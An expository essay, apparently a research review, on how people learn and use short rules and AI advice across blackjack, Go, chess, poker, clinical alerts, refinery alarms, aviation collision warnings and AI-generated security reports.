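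An even shorter rule is to assume that all the dealer's unseen cards count ten. If the dealer shows a 6, the player imagines 16, expects the dealer to draw and bust, and stands. If the dealer shows a 7, the player imagines 17 and has to draw to beat it. Fewer than a third of cards count ten, so the assumption is false, but for totals from 12 to 16 with no ace it gives the right answer except with 12 against a 2 or a 3. *A heuristic based on transparently false likelihoods improves gamblers expected value* used fieldwork and interviews with players to show that a rule based on obviously wrong odds can improve their results in practice.

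A beginner should probably leave the exception for 12 until the main rule is automatic. On the same assumption of a very large pack, a player starts with 12 (leaving out pairs) against a dealer's 2 or 3 about once in 78 hands. Drawing instead of standing gains 3.9% of the bet against a 2 and 1.9% against a 3, which comes to about 37p per hundred hands at £10 a hand. But standing on 12 against a 7 costs about 26% of the bet, or £2.62 on a £10 bet. If learning the exception confused the player into making that mistake once in 700 hands, it would cancel the whole gain.

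Other additions help the player far more. The basic strategy ignores which cards have already been dealt, and the casino keeps a small advantage over anyone who follows it. Thorp's *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One* showed in 1960 that another strategy gives the player the advantage by using the fact that each hand changes the odds for the next. The player has to keep track of cards as well as remember a table, so only someone who can keep this up in a casino can expect to win more than they lose.

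### Why players depart from it

In the 1980s the psychologists Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar recorded the blackjack play of 112 people at a casino in Amsterdam and interviewed many of them. Basic strategy had been in print for decades, but players still departed from it, typically by playing too cautiously. They stood on totals such as 15 or 16 when they should have drawn, apparently to avoid busting.

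Blackjack players can't easily learn from experience to draw on 16 against a dealer's 7. Standing loses about 74% of the time, and drawing is better by only 6% of the bet on average, so a player usually loses either way and would need a very long record to notice the difference. A player who draws and busts also loses immediately because of their own choice, while one who stands and loses can blame the dealer's luck.

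Not knowing the correct strategy does not fully explain why people depart from it. In *Departures From Sensible Play in Computer Blackjack* (2000), university students had the correct advice on the screen while they played. It affected their decisions at first, but they eventually abandoned it for riskier strategies. Players were more optimistic about winning with their own strategies, and the researchers suggest that people are less likely to stick with a standard strategy when they are losing. Too much caution was not these students' main problem, so a single warning such as "don't be afraid to bust" would not correct everyone.

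Phillips and Amrhein (1989) found in *Factors Influencing Wagers in Simulated Blackjack* that departures from the best play depended partly on how long players had to decide, as well as on their short-term chances of winning and how much control they felt they had. Only twelve people took part, so the study provides little evidence about the size of these effects.

These departures complicate the trade-off. A shorter table reduces losses from forgetting an entry or reading the wrong column, but it doesn't help a player who knows the right entry and decides to ignore it. Players could even ignore a shorter table more often if it looks too crude to trust.

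### Rare cases and changed conditions

The kitchen game gives critics of short rules some evidence, because players learned a good rule without learning what it depended on. The server should never cook when all three workers are present, but has to cook two of the four burgers once the chef has gone. Bastani and colleagues asked people who had played only with a full staff to choose a tip for a kitchen without a chef, and these players most often chose the tip that the server shouldn't cook.

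The complete strategy for three workers would fail in the same way, because it also keeps the server away from cooking, so length is not really the problem. A short rule may even be easier to replace, because people have less to relearn. But somebody has to notice the change and find the new rule. Bastani and colleagues had to record another 172 people playing without the chef, and players still took several rounds to accept the new tip.

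The objection about rare cases is harder to answer because the methods remove such cases on purpose. AI-Interpret discards small groups of choices, and the kitchen algorithm drops any tip that applies in less than 10% of recorded situations. This is reasonable because estimates from a handful of cases are unreliable. Leaving out a rare case also makes little difference to the average result if the stakes are always similar, as they are for a player who bets £10 on every hand of blackjack.

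The average is a bad guide when a rare case can be disastrous. In the invented example at the start, the short strategy was ahead by 5 points per use. Suppose the designer overlooked a case that comes up once in a thousand uses when estimating the short strategy's value. If the short strategy does more than 5,000 points worse than the full one in that case, the full strategy is better. A trial with a few hundred users could easily miss the case.

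One remedy is to add a condition for when to stop using the rule, such as "if the chef is away, ask for new instructions". This adds a line and works only for exceptions the designer has thought of. Another is to have a computer check for rare cases while the person follows the short rule for everything else. The rule stays short, but its safety depends on the person noticing a warning that rarely comes and acting on it in time.

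## What players have learned from superhuman programs in Go, chess and poker

The strongest programs for Go, chess and poker play strategies far too large to print, unlike blackjack's basic strategy, which fits on a card. Professionals in all three games now study with such programs. They can memorise a program's lines of play, study examples until they know what to do in new positions, or follow short rules that summarise what the program does.

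### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues tested whether professionals played better afterwards. They used 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game.

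For every move, a later program called KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each. The researchers then calculated

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97.

The quality of Go players' moves had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. The researchers also identified the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in their records. That move had been coming later and later as the records grew, but after AlphaGo it came earlier.

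The new moves also improved. Before AlphaGo, they scored 0.61 points below other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, other moves gained 0.60 points and new ones gained 1.11, which left new moves only 0.09 points worse on average. These figures don't show that experimenting caused the general improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open.

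### Copied openings or better judgement

Professionals could have raised their scores by memorising KataGo's favourite openings. Shin and colleagues tried several ways of ruling this out:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before, but quality rose here too.
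- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised line would no longer apply. These replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, dated just before AlphaGo's win. If players had been copying such games, many of their new moves would no longer have counted as new. The trend hardly changed.

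This is good evidence against the simplest kind of copying, repeating a whole opening move by move. It is weaker evidence against copying in pieces, because Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner and can use one even when the rest of the board is unlike any earlier game. A player could also have copied a move that differs from KataGo's first choice, since it may be KataGo's second choice or another program's first.

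An earlier study suggests that what the professionals learned improved only their early moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with the choices of another program, Leela Zero. Games averaged 216 moves, counting both players, and the average move reduced the player's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Play improved in the first 50 moves of a game, but not visibly in moves 51 to 140, where the players' moves were reducing their chances the most.

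If players' general judgement had improved, their middle-game play should have improved somewhat too. The researchers suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex and varied for players to find principles that carry over from one game to the next.

Professional Go players hardly improved between March 2016 and October 2017, when they could see AlphaGo's moves but not the analysis behind them. Their play improved markedly soon after Leela Zero became freely available, followed by similar programs and teaching tools. Players could now enter any position, see the estimated chance of winning after each possible move, and find out how the program would answer a different move.

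Shin and colleagues conclude that players need to see a program's reasoning as well as its actions. But a win rate explains little about why a move is good, and the new programs also gave every player an unlimited supply of examples from their own games, which may have mattered just as much. Players who had no access to the programs during military service did not improve. This supports the view that the programs caused other players' improvement, though conscripts probably also had less time for Go.

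The same measure also shows how much following a program differs from having learned from it. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online tournament match, and later confessed. Over the first 50 moves, her choices in that match lost an average of 1.02 percentage points each, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

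The Go records can't show which ideas the players took from the programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach particular ideas and measure the result. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers, and looked for concepts in five steps:

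1. Collect positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. Any idea behind the disagreement is probably one that AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with worse lines that it considered. Find weights *v*, as many of them zero as possible, that give the preferred line a higher total at each step: *v* · *z*(preferred) > *v* · *z*(worse), where *z* is the network's numbers for the position. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.
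3. Find other positions that fit the same weights. These are the examples of the concept.
4. Test whether the concept is teachable. The pupil is an early version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the finished one in less than 20% of the examples. Train it on some examples and test it on the rest, then compare the result with training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
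5. Test whether the concept is new to people. Try to rebuild its weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games, and keep it only if AlphaZero's games always give the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

The researchers kept fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts. They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each of them three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all, counting repeats. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

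| Grandmaster | Right before study | Right after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because a simple calculation from eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles across the 13 concepts gives at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

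A larger problem is that the study had no control group. Grandmasters who had just seen dozens of strange but correct moves may have started looking for strange moves in general. The researchers mention this possibility, but they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions, the same comparison the researchers made when they taught the network. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but each test had only about 12, so a grandmaster's second set could well have been easier than the first.

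One of the concepts shows how hard the grandmasters' task was. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

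The grandmaster who studied this concept got none of four answers right beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common. If the gain was real, the grandmaster had learned to carry out part of a strategy that nobody could put into words. Michie's human window also required reasons that a person can follow, but here the only test of an answer was whether it matched AlphaZero's choice.

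### A poker strategy with 13.8 trillion entries

In chess and Go both players can see everything, but poker players hide their cards, so a good strategy has to be unpredictable. The smallest version of poker that people play competitively is two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet and the number of raises. In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced a nearly perfect strategy for it in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*.

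A player can face 319 trillion different decisions in this game, or 13.8 trillion after merging those that differ only by symmetry. Reading the strategy for the merged decisions, at one per second without a break, would take about 437,000 years.

The researchers' program played against itself. For each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than the program's actual play, and it chose actions with higher totals more often. It reset negative totals to zero, so it could return to an action that had looked bad as soon as that action proved useful. The calculation took 68.5 days on 200 computers and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

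The best possible opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the basic unit of stakes) per game against the resulting strategy. After playing 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, that opponent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

With help from Bryce Paradis, a former professional, the researchers picked out a few lessons for players. When the dealer acts first, the strategy just matches the opponent's bet only 0.06% of the time, and otherwise raises or folds. As the dealer, it also almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round, although some strong players often do. The other player should fold fewer hands than most people would.

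The lessons about the dealer are easy to remember because the strategy does nearly the same thing every time, but much of the rest is harder to summarise.

### Why a good bluffer has to be unpredictable

For each decision, the solved strategy assigns a probability to every action, for example raising 70% of the time and folding 30%. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*. A small game in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) shows why a player would want one.

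Suppose there is $1 in the pot. Ann is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Bob always has a middling hand. Ann can bet $1, and Bob can then call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). Ann should always bet the unbeatable hand, but how often should she bluff with the worthless one?

| How often Ann bluffs | Bob's best reply | Ann's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
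| Never | Always fold | $0.50 |
| Half the time | Calling and folding are equally good | $0.75 |
| Always | Always call | $0.50 |

If Ann bluffs a fraction *s* of the time and Bob replies as well as possible, she makes |*s* − ½| ÷ 2 dollars less per deal than with perfect play. Bluffing 40% of the time instead of 50% costs her at most five cents a deal. Poker solvers, which players use to calculate mixed strategies, may recommend betting 33.4% of the time, but in a game like this one a player could round that to a third and lose almost nothing.

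Being unpredictable is harder. People who try to invent a random sequence usually switch too often, because long runs don't look random to them. If Ann rarely bluffs twice in a row, Bob can notice and fold to her next bet after he catches her bluffing. She can avoid this by using the second hand of a watch to decide when to bet. If she bets only when it is in the first 20 seconds of a minute, she will bet 33.3% of the time.

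Ann can't learn which rate to use from a watch, though, or from experience. If Bob calls half the time, her bluffs break even on average, so her average winnings will be the same whether she bluffs 40% of the time or 60%. A wrong rate loses her money only when an opponent notices it. To play the full strategy, she would have to know the right rates for a vast number of situations without ever getting clear feedback on most of them.

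### The reasons behind a solver's decimals

*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) calls poker solvers "silent oracles" because they give exact frequencies but no reasons. Sometimes a person can supply the reason. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) gives the solution to a game in which two players each put in 50 cents and draw one card from a pack numbered 1 to 10. The first player may bet up to $3, in ten-cent steps, and the second can call or fold.

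In the solution, a player holding the 1 should bet $0.10 with probability 0.091, $0.60 with probability 0.266 and $1.80 with probability 0.643. A player holding the 2 should bet $0.30 with probability 0.231 and $0.60 with probability 0.109, and otherwise not bet. One line of algebra accounts for all of these numbers, although they look arbitrary.

Someone who calls a bet of *b* dollars wins 1 + *b* from a bluff and loses *b* to a strong hand. Calling and folding are equally good when

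bluffs per strong hand = *b* ÷ (1 + *b*).

| Bet | Strong card that makes this bet | *b* ÷ (1 + *b*) | Bluffs in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 7 | 0.091 | 0.091 with the 1 |
| $0.30 | 8 | 0.231 | 0.231 with the 2 |
| $0.60 | 9 | 0.375 | 0.266 with the 1, plus 0.109 with the 2 |
| $1.80 | 10 | 0.643 | 0.643 with the 1 |

In the poker solver's strategy, every bluff is the same size as a bet made with a strong hand, so an opponent can't identify it by size alone. A player who knows the formula for bluffing frequency can work out how often to bluff at each size and see why the answer is right, but still has to get the sizes from the solver.

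### Ganzfried's short rules for poker

The computer scientist Sam Ganzfried has tried to get such rules from solvers automatically. Ganzfried and Yusuf solved 100,000 versions of the ten-card game, each with different chances of drawing each card, and fitted a decision tree with four levels of questions to the solutions. They took two rules from it:

- If your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the hands your opponent could have, don't bet, or bet very little.
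- If it beats 95% of them, and at least 10% of your opponent's possible hands are strong, bet everything.

The first rule fits the game in the table well. The cards from 3 to 8 beat between 22% and 78% of the other cards, and in the solution a player either doesn't bet them or bets at most $0.30. The second rule fits less well. A player following it would bet $3 with the 10, since it beats every other card, but the bet in the solution is $1.80.

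The rules also don't cover bluffing. Opponents will soon stop calling someone who makes large bets only with excellent hands. Ganzfried and Yusuf recognise the danger of betting different amounts with weak and strong hands, but they measured how closely the tree matched the solver's bets, not how much an opponent could win from someone using it.

Ganzfried and Chiswick studied how often a player should call a bet. The usual rule is to call just often enough that bluffing with a worthless hand breaks even. With a pot of *P* and a bet of *b*, this means calling *P* ÷ (*P* + *b*) of the time, or half the time when the bet equals the pot. But if the bettor is likely to have the better hand, the player should fold more often.

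Let *R* be the chance that the bettor's hand is better, counting ties as half. The new rule starts with the usual calling frequency and, if *R* is above 0.5, subtracts half of the excess. When the bet equals the pot, the usual frequency is 0.50, so if *R* is 0.8, the player calls 0.50 − 0.15 = 35% of the time.

The researchers compared several rules with the solutions to 300,000 small games, 100,000 for each of three bet sizes. They report mean squared errors, and the square root of each gives the typical error in the calling rate.

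| Rule | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 0.0086 | 9.3 percentage points |
| New rule | 0.0032 | 5.7 |
| New rule, but call 1 − *R* of the time when *R* is above 0.75 | 0.0024 | 4.9 |
| Formula with six coefficients | 0.0015 | 3.8 |

Ganzfried and Chiswick describe the new rule as an improvement of over 60%, which is correct for the squared error, but the typical error fell by 39%. They preferred this rule to the more accurate ones because people could remember it and use it during a game.

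The extra accuracy of the longer formulas might disappear in practice, because a player has to guess *R*. When *R* is above 0.5, misjudging it by 0.1 changes the answer by five percentage points, more than the difference between the new rule and the best formula.

The calling rule does have the practical advantage of needing little deliberate randomising. A player who should call 35% of the time can call with the best 35% of the hands they might hold at that point. The opponent can't see the cards, so the decision is still unpredictable.

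Neither paper tested its rules on people, and *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) still lists experiments on people as future work. The games also had ten cards and no raises, so real poker may need more than rules of this kind. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that even detailed written rules alone are not a strong strategy, but language models played competitively when they used the rules to guide their decisions.

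### Examples, memorised lines and rules compared

Memorising a line requires the least understanding, but it stops helping once the opponent departs from the line, which in professional Go usually happens within 20 moves. A rule such as the one for calling in poker covers far more situations, but it is somewhat less accurate and the player has to estimate its inputs. The chess study suggests that examples can teach ideas that nobody has managed to turn into a rule, but its four pupils were among the best players in the world and could relate a new pattern to those they had learned over decades.

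Less expert players may get little from the same examples. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the lines chess programs recommend are often too difficult for most players, especially non-experts. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) points to one reason. Programs keep positions complicated throughout a game, while humans tend to simplify them. Stronger players can handle more complexity than weaker ones.

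A program rates a move on the assumption that equally good moves will follow. An amateur who copies a brilliant sacrifice and then can't find the next five moves would have done better with a simpler move. This resembles the harm in the Island Game, where people may have remembered only the first part of a strategy. A program would be more useful to amateurs if it recommended the move with the best results for players of their strength, even if a champion would reject it.

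Explanations in words could also help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that learning from superhuman programs is easier than ever, now that models can justify their moves in English. That may be right, but a justification can be fluent without teaching anything. In the trial with faulty circuits, the models used as judges gave high ratings to explanations by early 2025 models, but people who read those explanations did no better than people who had learned alone.

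## How many alerts and recommendations people act on

A chess player who studies with a program decides when to consult it, but doctors, refinery operators and pilots often get advice they did not ask for while they are busy with something else. Each piece of advice may take only seconds to read, but more keeps coming. *Alert fatigue* is when people respond less to alerts as they get more of them, or as more of them turn out not to matter.

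### Reminders and drug warnings in New York clinics

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about allergies and drug interactions. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

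Clinicians who got more reminders per appointment accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82), after adjusting for differences among the clinicians and their patients. The rate was also 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats (rate ratio 0.90, 0.86 to 0.95). A repeat was the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and repeats made up 26% of the typical clinician's reminders.

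The first ratio has an odd consequence. Suppose a clinician who gets one reminder per appointment accepts 40% of them, and the rate falls by 30% with each reminder added:

| Reminders per appointment | Share accepted | Number accepted per appointment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.48 |

The fourth reminder lowers the total number that the clinician acts on, and the median clinician in the study got 3.2. The turning point is uncertain, because the two ends of the ratio's confidence interval would put it at two reminders or at five. Ancker and colleagues also compared clinicians who got different numbers of reminders and did not change how many anyone got. Clinicians with more reminders may have had less useful ones, in which case removing some at random would help less than the table suggests.

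More recent override rates vary widely. Rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which may well have been sensible.

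An override is therefore not necessarily a mistake. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, with rates from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. The rate differed even more by patient history. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before and 4% for the others (37 of 949, calculated from the paper's figures). A doctor may reasonably think that a patient who has already tolerated a drug can take it again, though earlier use doesn't prove that the next dose is safe.

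### Overload and learned distrust

People might ignore alerts because they lack the time or attention to read them all, or because they have learned that most are irrelevant. People who have learned to distrust alerts dismiss them even when there are few. Removing any alerts should reduce overload, but trust should return only if the irrelevant ones are removed.

In the New York data, clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments accepted alerts at about the same rate as the rest, which does not support the simplest version of overload, in which busy people ignore more alerts. The effect of repeats fits distrust better. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. But a clinician who dismisses the same warning twice may just be consistent, and Ancker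 and colleagues counted repeats as a form of overload because dismissing them takes effort. Their study can't fully separate overload from distrust.

A hospital's override rate can fall after it removes alerts, even if staff respond to the remaining alerts as they did before. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. The same fall could have happened if the pharmacists had been acting on 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then act on 7 of 50, which is an override rate of 86%. A better test of whether staff respond differently would compare how often they act on the important alerts before and after the change.

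A laboratory experiment can vary overload and distrust separately. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton found that the rate of alarms affected how well people detected them, but the share of relevant alarms did not. This favours overload as the explanation, but people in an experiment have little time to learn distrust, whereas the New York health centres had used their record system since 2003.

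That history also weakens a test of whether clinicians respond less to alerts as the novelty wears off. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, about flu vaccination, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But clinicians who had learned to distrust reminders in general could have ignored a new one from its first day. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

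On balance, the clinical evidence suggests that clinicians ignore alerts more because the alerts are irrelevant than because of workload, though the number of alerts at one appointment probably matters too. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because they were so poor that staff did not rely on them. A system that nobody uses could therefore score well on a survey of how tired people feel.

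### The alarms before the Milford Haven explosion

Refinery operators have less time to act on an alert than doctors, who can usually dismiss a reminder and return to it at the next visit. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators shut down most of the affected units but kept the catalytic cracker running. The outlet valve on one of its vessels was closed, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons filled the vessel and overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the disturbance began.

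In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the official inquiry. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive number of alarms among the failures because it made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, displays that gave no overview of the process, and the attempt to keep the unit running. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it, although the valve reading would still have been false.

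### Where the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes comes from

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published a guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, which is now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, give the ratings from the first edition:

| Situation | Alarms per 10 minutes | Rating |
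|---|---|---|
| Normal running, on average | Under 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| | Over 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Over 100 | Excessive; operators very likely to stop using the system |

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, similarly limits alarms to one or two per ten minutes in steady running, and fewer than ten in any ten minutes. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* draws on both documents to define an *alarm flood*. A flood starts when operators get more alarms than they can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five.

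Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* attributes these limits largely to the practical experience of committee members; they did not come from experiments. Guidance quoted in exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* bases them on the time an operator needs to detect an alarm, diagnose the cause, act, and confirm that the action worked. The limit for normal running is much lower because operators also have other duties. One alarm in ten minutes, or about 150 a day, generally leaves enough time for those duties, according to Chemical Engineering.

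Researchers later tested the limit for upsets. Reising and two colleagues filmed operators during realistic simulator training and estimated that an alarm took about 49 seconds to deal with. Earlier research on workload had advised against filling more than 80% of a person's time. In ten minutes, an operator can then handle

(0.8 × 600) ÷ 49 = 9.8 alarms,

which is almost exactly the guideline's figure. At 49 seconds each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken the two operators nearly two hours.

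Experiments at Louisiana State University suggest a higher limit. In the first, engineering and construction students ran a simulated pipeline. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that they responded equally fast at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms in ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) calls the drop in performance between 10 and 20 alarms severe.

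In the second experiment, 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators faced 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour at a time. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) found that response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue built up. Operators handled the urgent alarms first and let the low-priority ones wait.

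The professionals also tried the students' version. They were no faster than the students when ten alarms arrived in ten minutes, but about twice as fast when 20 did. A plant manager who watched a novice and a veteran on a quiet day could easily conclude they were equally good.

Operators in the experiments only had to respond to alarms, so the results are an upper limit. In a real upset, operators also have to talk to colleagues, adjust equipment and work out what has gone wrong, and some alarms need several minutes of attention. The guideline's limit of ten is cautious, but raising it to 25 based on these results would assume that operators have no other work.

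Plants meet the alarm limit for normal running much more often than the one for upsets. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged one to two. But only two consoles never had more than 20 alarms in a ten-minute period, and those two may not have had a serious upset. Twenty-four had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. The companies tended to supply data from their better consoles.

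A monthly average can hide an alarm flood. A console with one alarm every ten minutes has 4,320 in a 30-day month, so a burst of 275 more would raise the average by only 6%. Lloyd's Register's *Alarm management volume 2* analysed 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships and found that they also had too many alarms during upsets, and an overwhelming number of nuisance alarms.

### Checklists on Qantas Flight 32, and a single spoken instruction

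On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The A380's monitoring system displays each fault with a checklist for dealing with it. David Evans, one of the five pilots in the cockpit, told the Royal Aeronautical Society that 43 messages appeared in the first minute. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew took about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures.

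The crew did not follow every instruction. Some messages called for moving fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft, but the pilots did not know whether the fuel system was still sound after the damage, so they left the fuel where it was. They landed safely in Singapore. They had two advantages that the Milford Haven operators lacked. The aircraft remained controllable, which gave them time, and two extra pilots were on board to share the work.

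Collision-avoidance systems can't allow pilots 50 minutes. They track nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely within seconds, speak an instruction such as "Climb". If both aircraft have the system, the systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. ACAS X, the successor to the current system, TCAS, takes its instructions from a table of millions of entries computed in advance. Like Thompson's endgame table, it gives no reasons, but the computer looks up the entry and the pilot never sees the table.

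Pilots do not always respond as a system's designers expect, even to a one-word instruction. The designers of TCAS assumed that a pilot would begin to respond within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, report radar data from the Boston area in which only 13% of responses met that standard. In nearly two-thirds of cases, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in about a quarter they moved the opposite way. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe.

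Moving opposite to a TCAS instruction can be disastrous because the other crew may be obeying its own instruction. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend just before TCAS told them to climb. They followed the controller and descended, while the other crew descended as TCAS instructed. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The TCAS advice was a single word, but the first crew still had to decide which of two instructions to obey.

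### AI-found software flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Software maintainers have more time per item than pilots do, but AI models can now produce reports of security flaws faster than maintainers can fix the flaws. Each report is advice to change a program, and making the change takes much longer than reading the report.

For each reported flaw, a maintainer has to reproduce the problem, judge whether an attacker could use it, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and release a new version. If each flaw took one working day, 1,000 reports would occupy one person for more than four years. The work is spread across many people, but some projects depend on a few volunteers. AI can save some of that time by writing fixes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept them.

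Maintainers who act on reports can still have a long list of unfixed flaws, because some may be recent and others too minor to fix first. Whether a backlog is dangerous depends on how many serious flaws are still open, and for how long.

### Advice that a system holds back

If extra advice makes people act on less of it, a system could give advice only when it is likely to help. Developers are already building AI models that decline to answer when unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such an adviser.

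The 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each problem had two good answers and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and on two of the middle four decisions it showed "No advice available." Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended answer.

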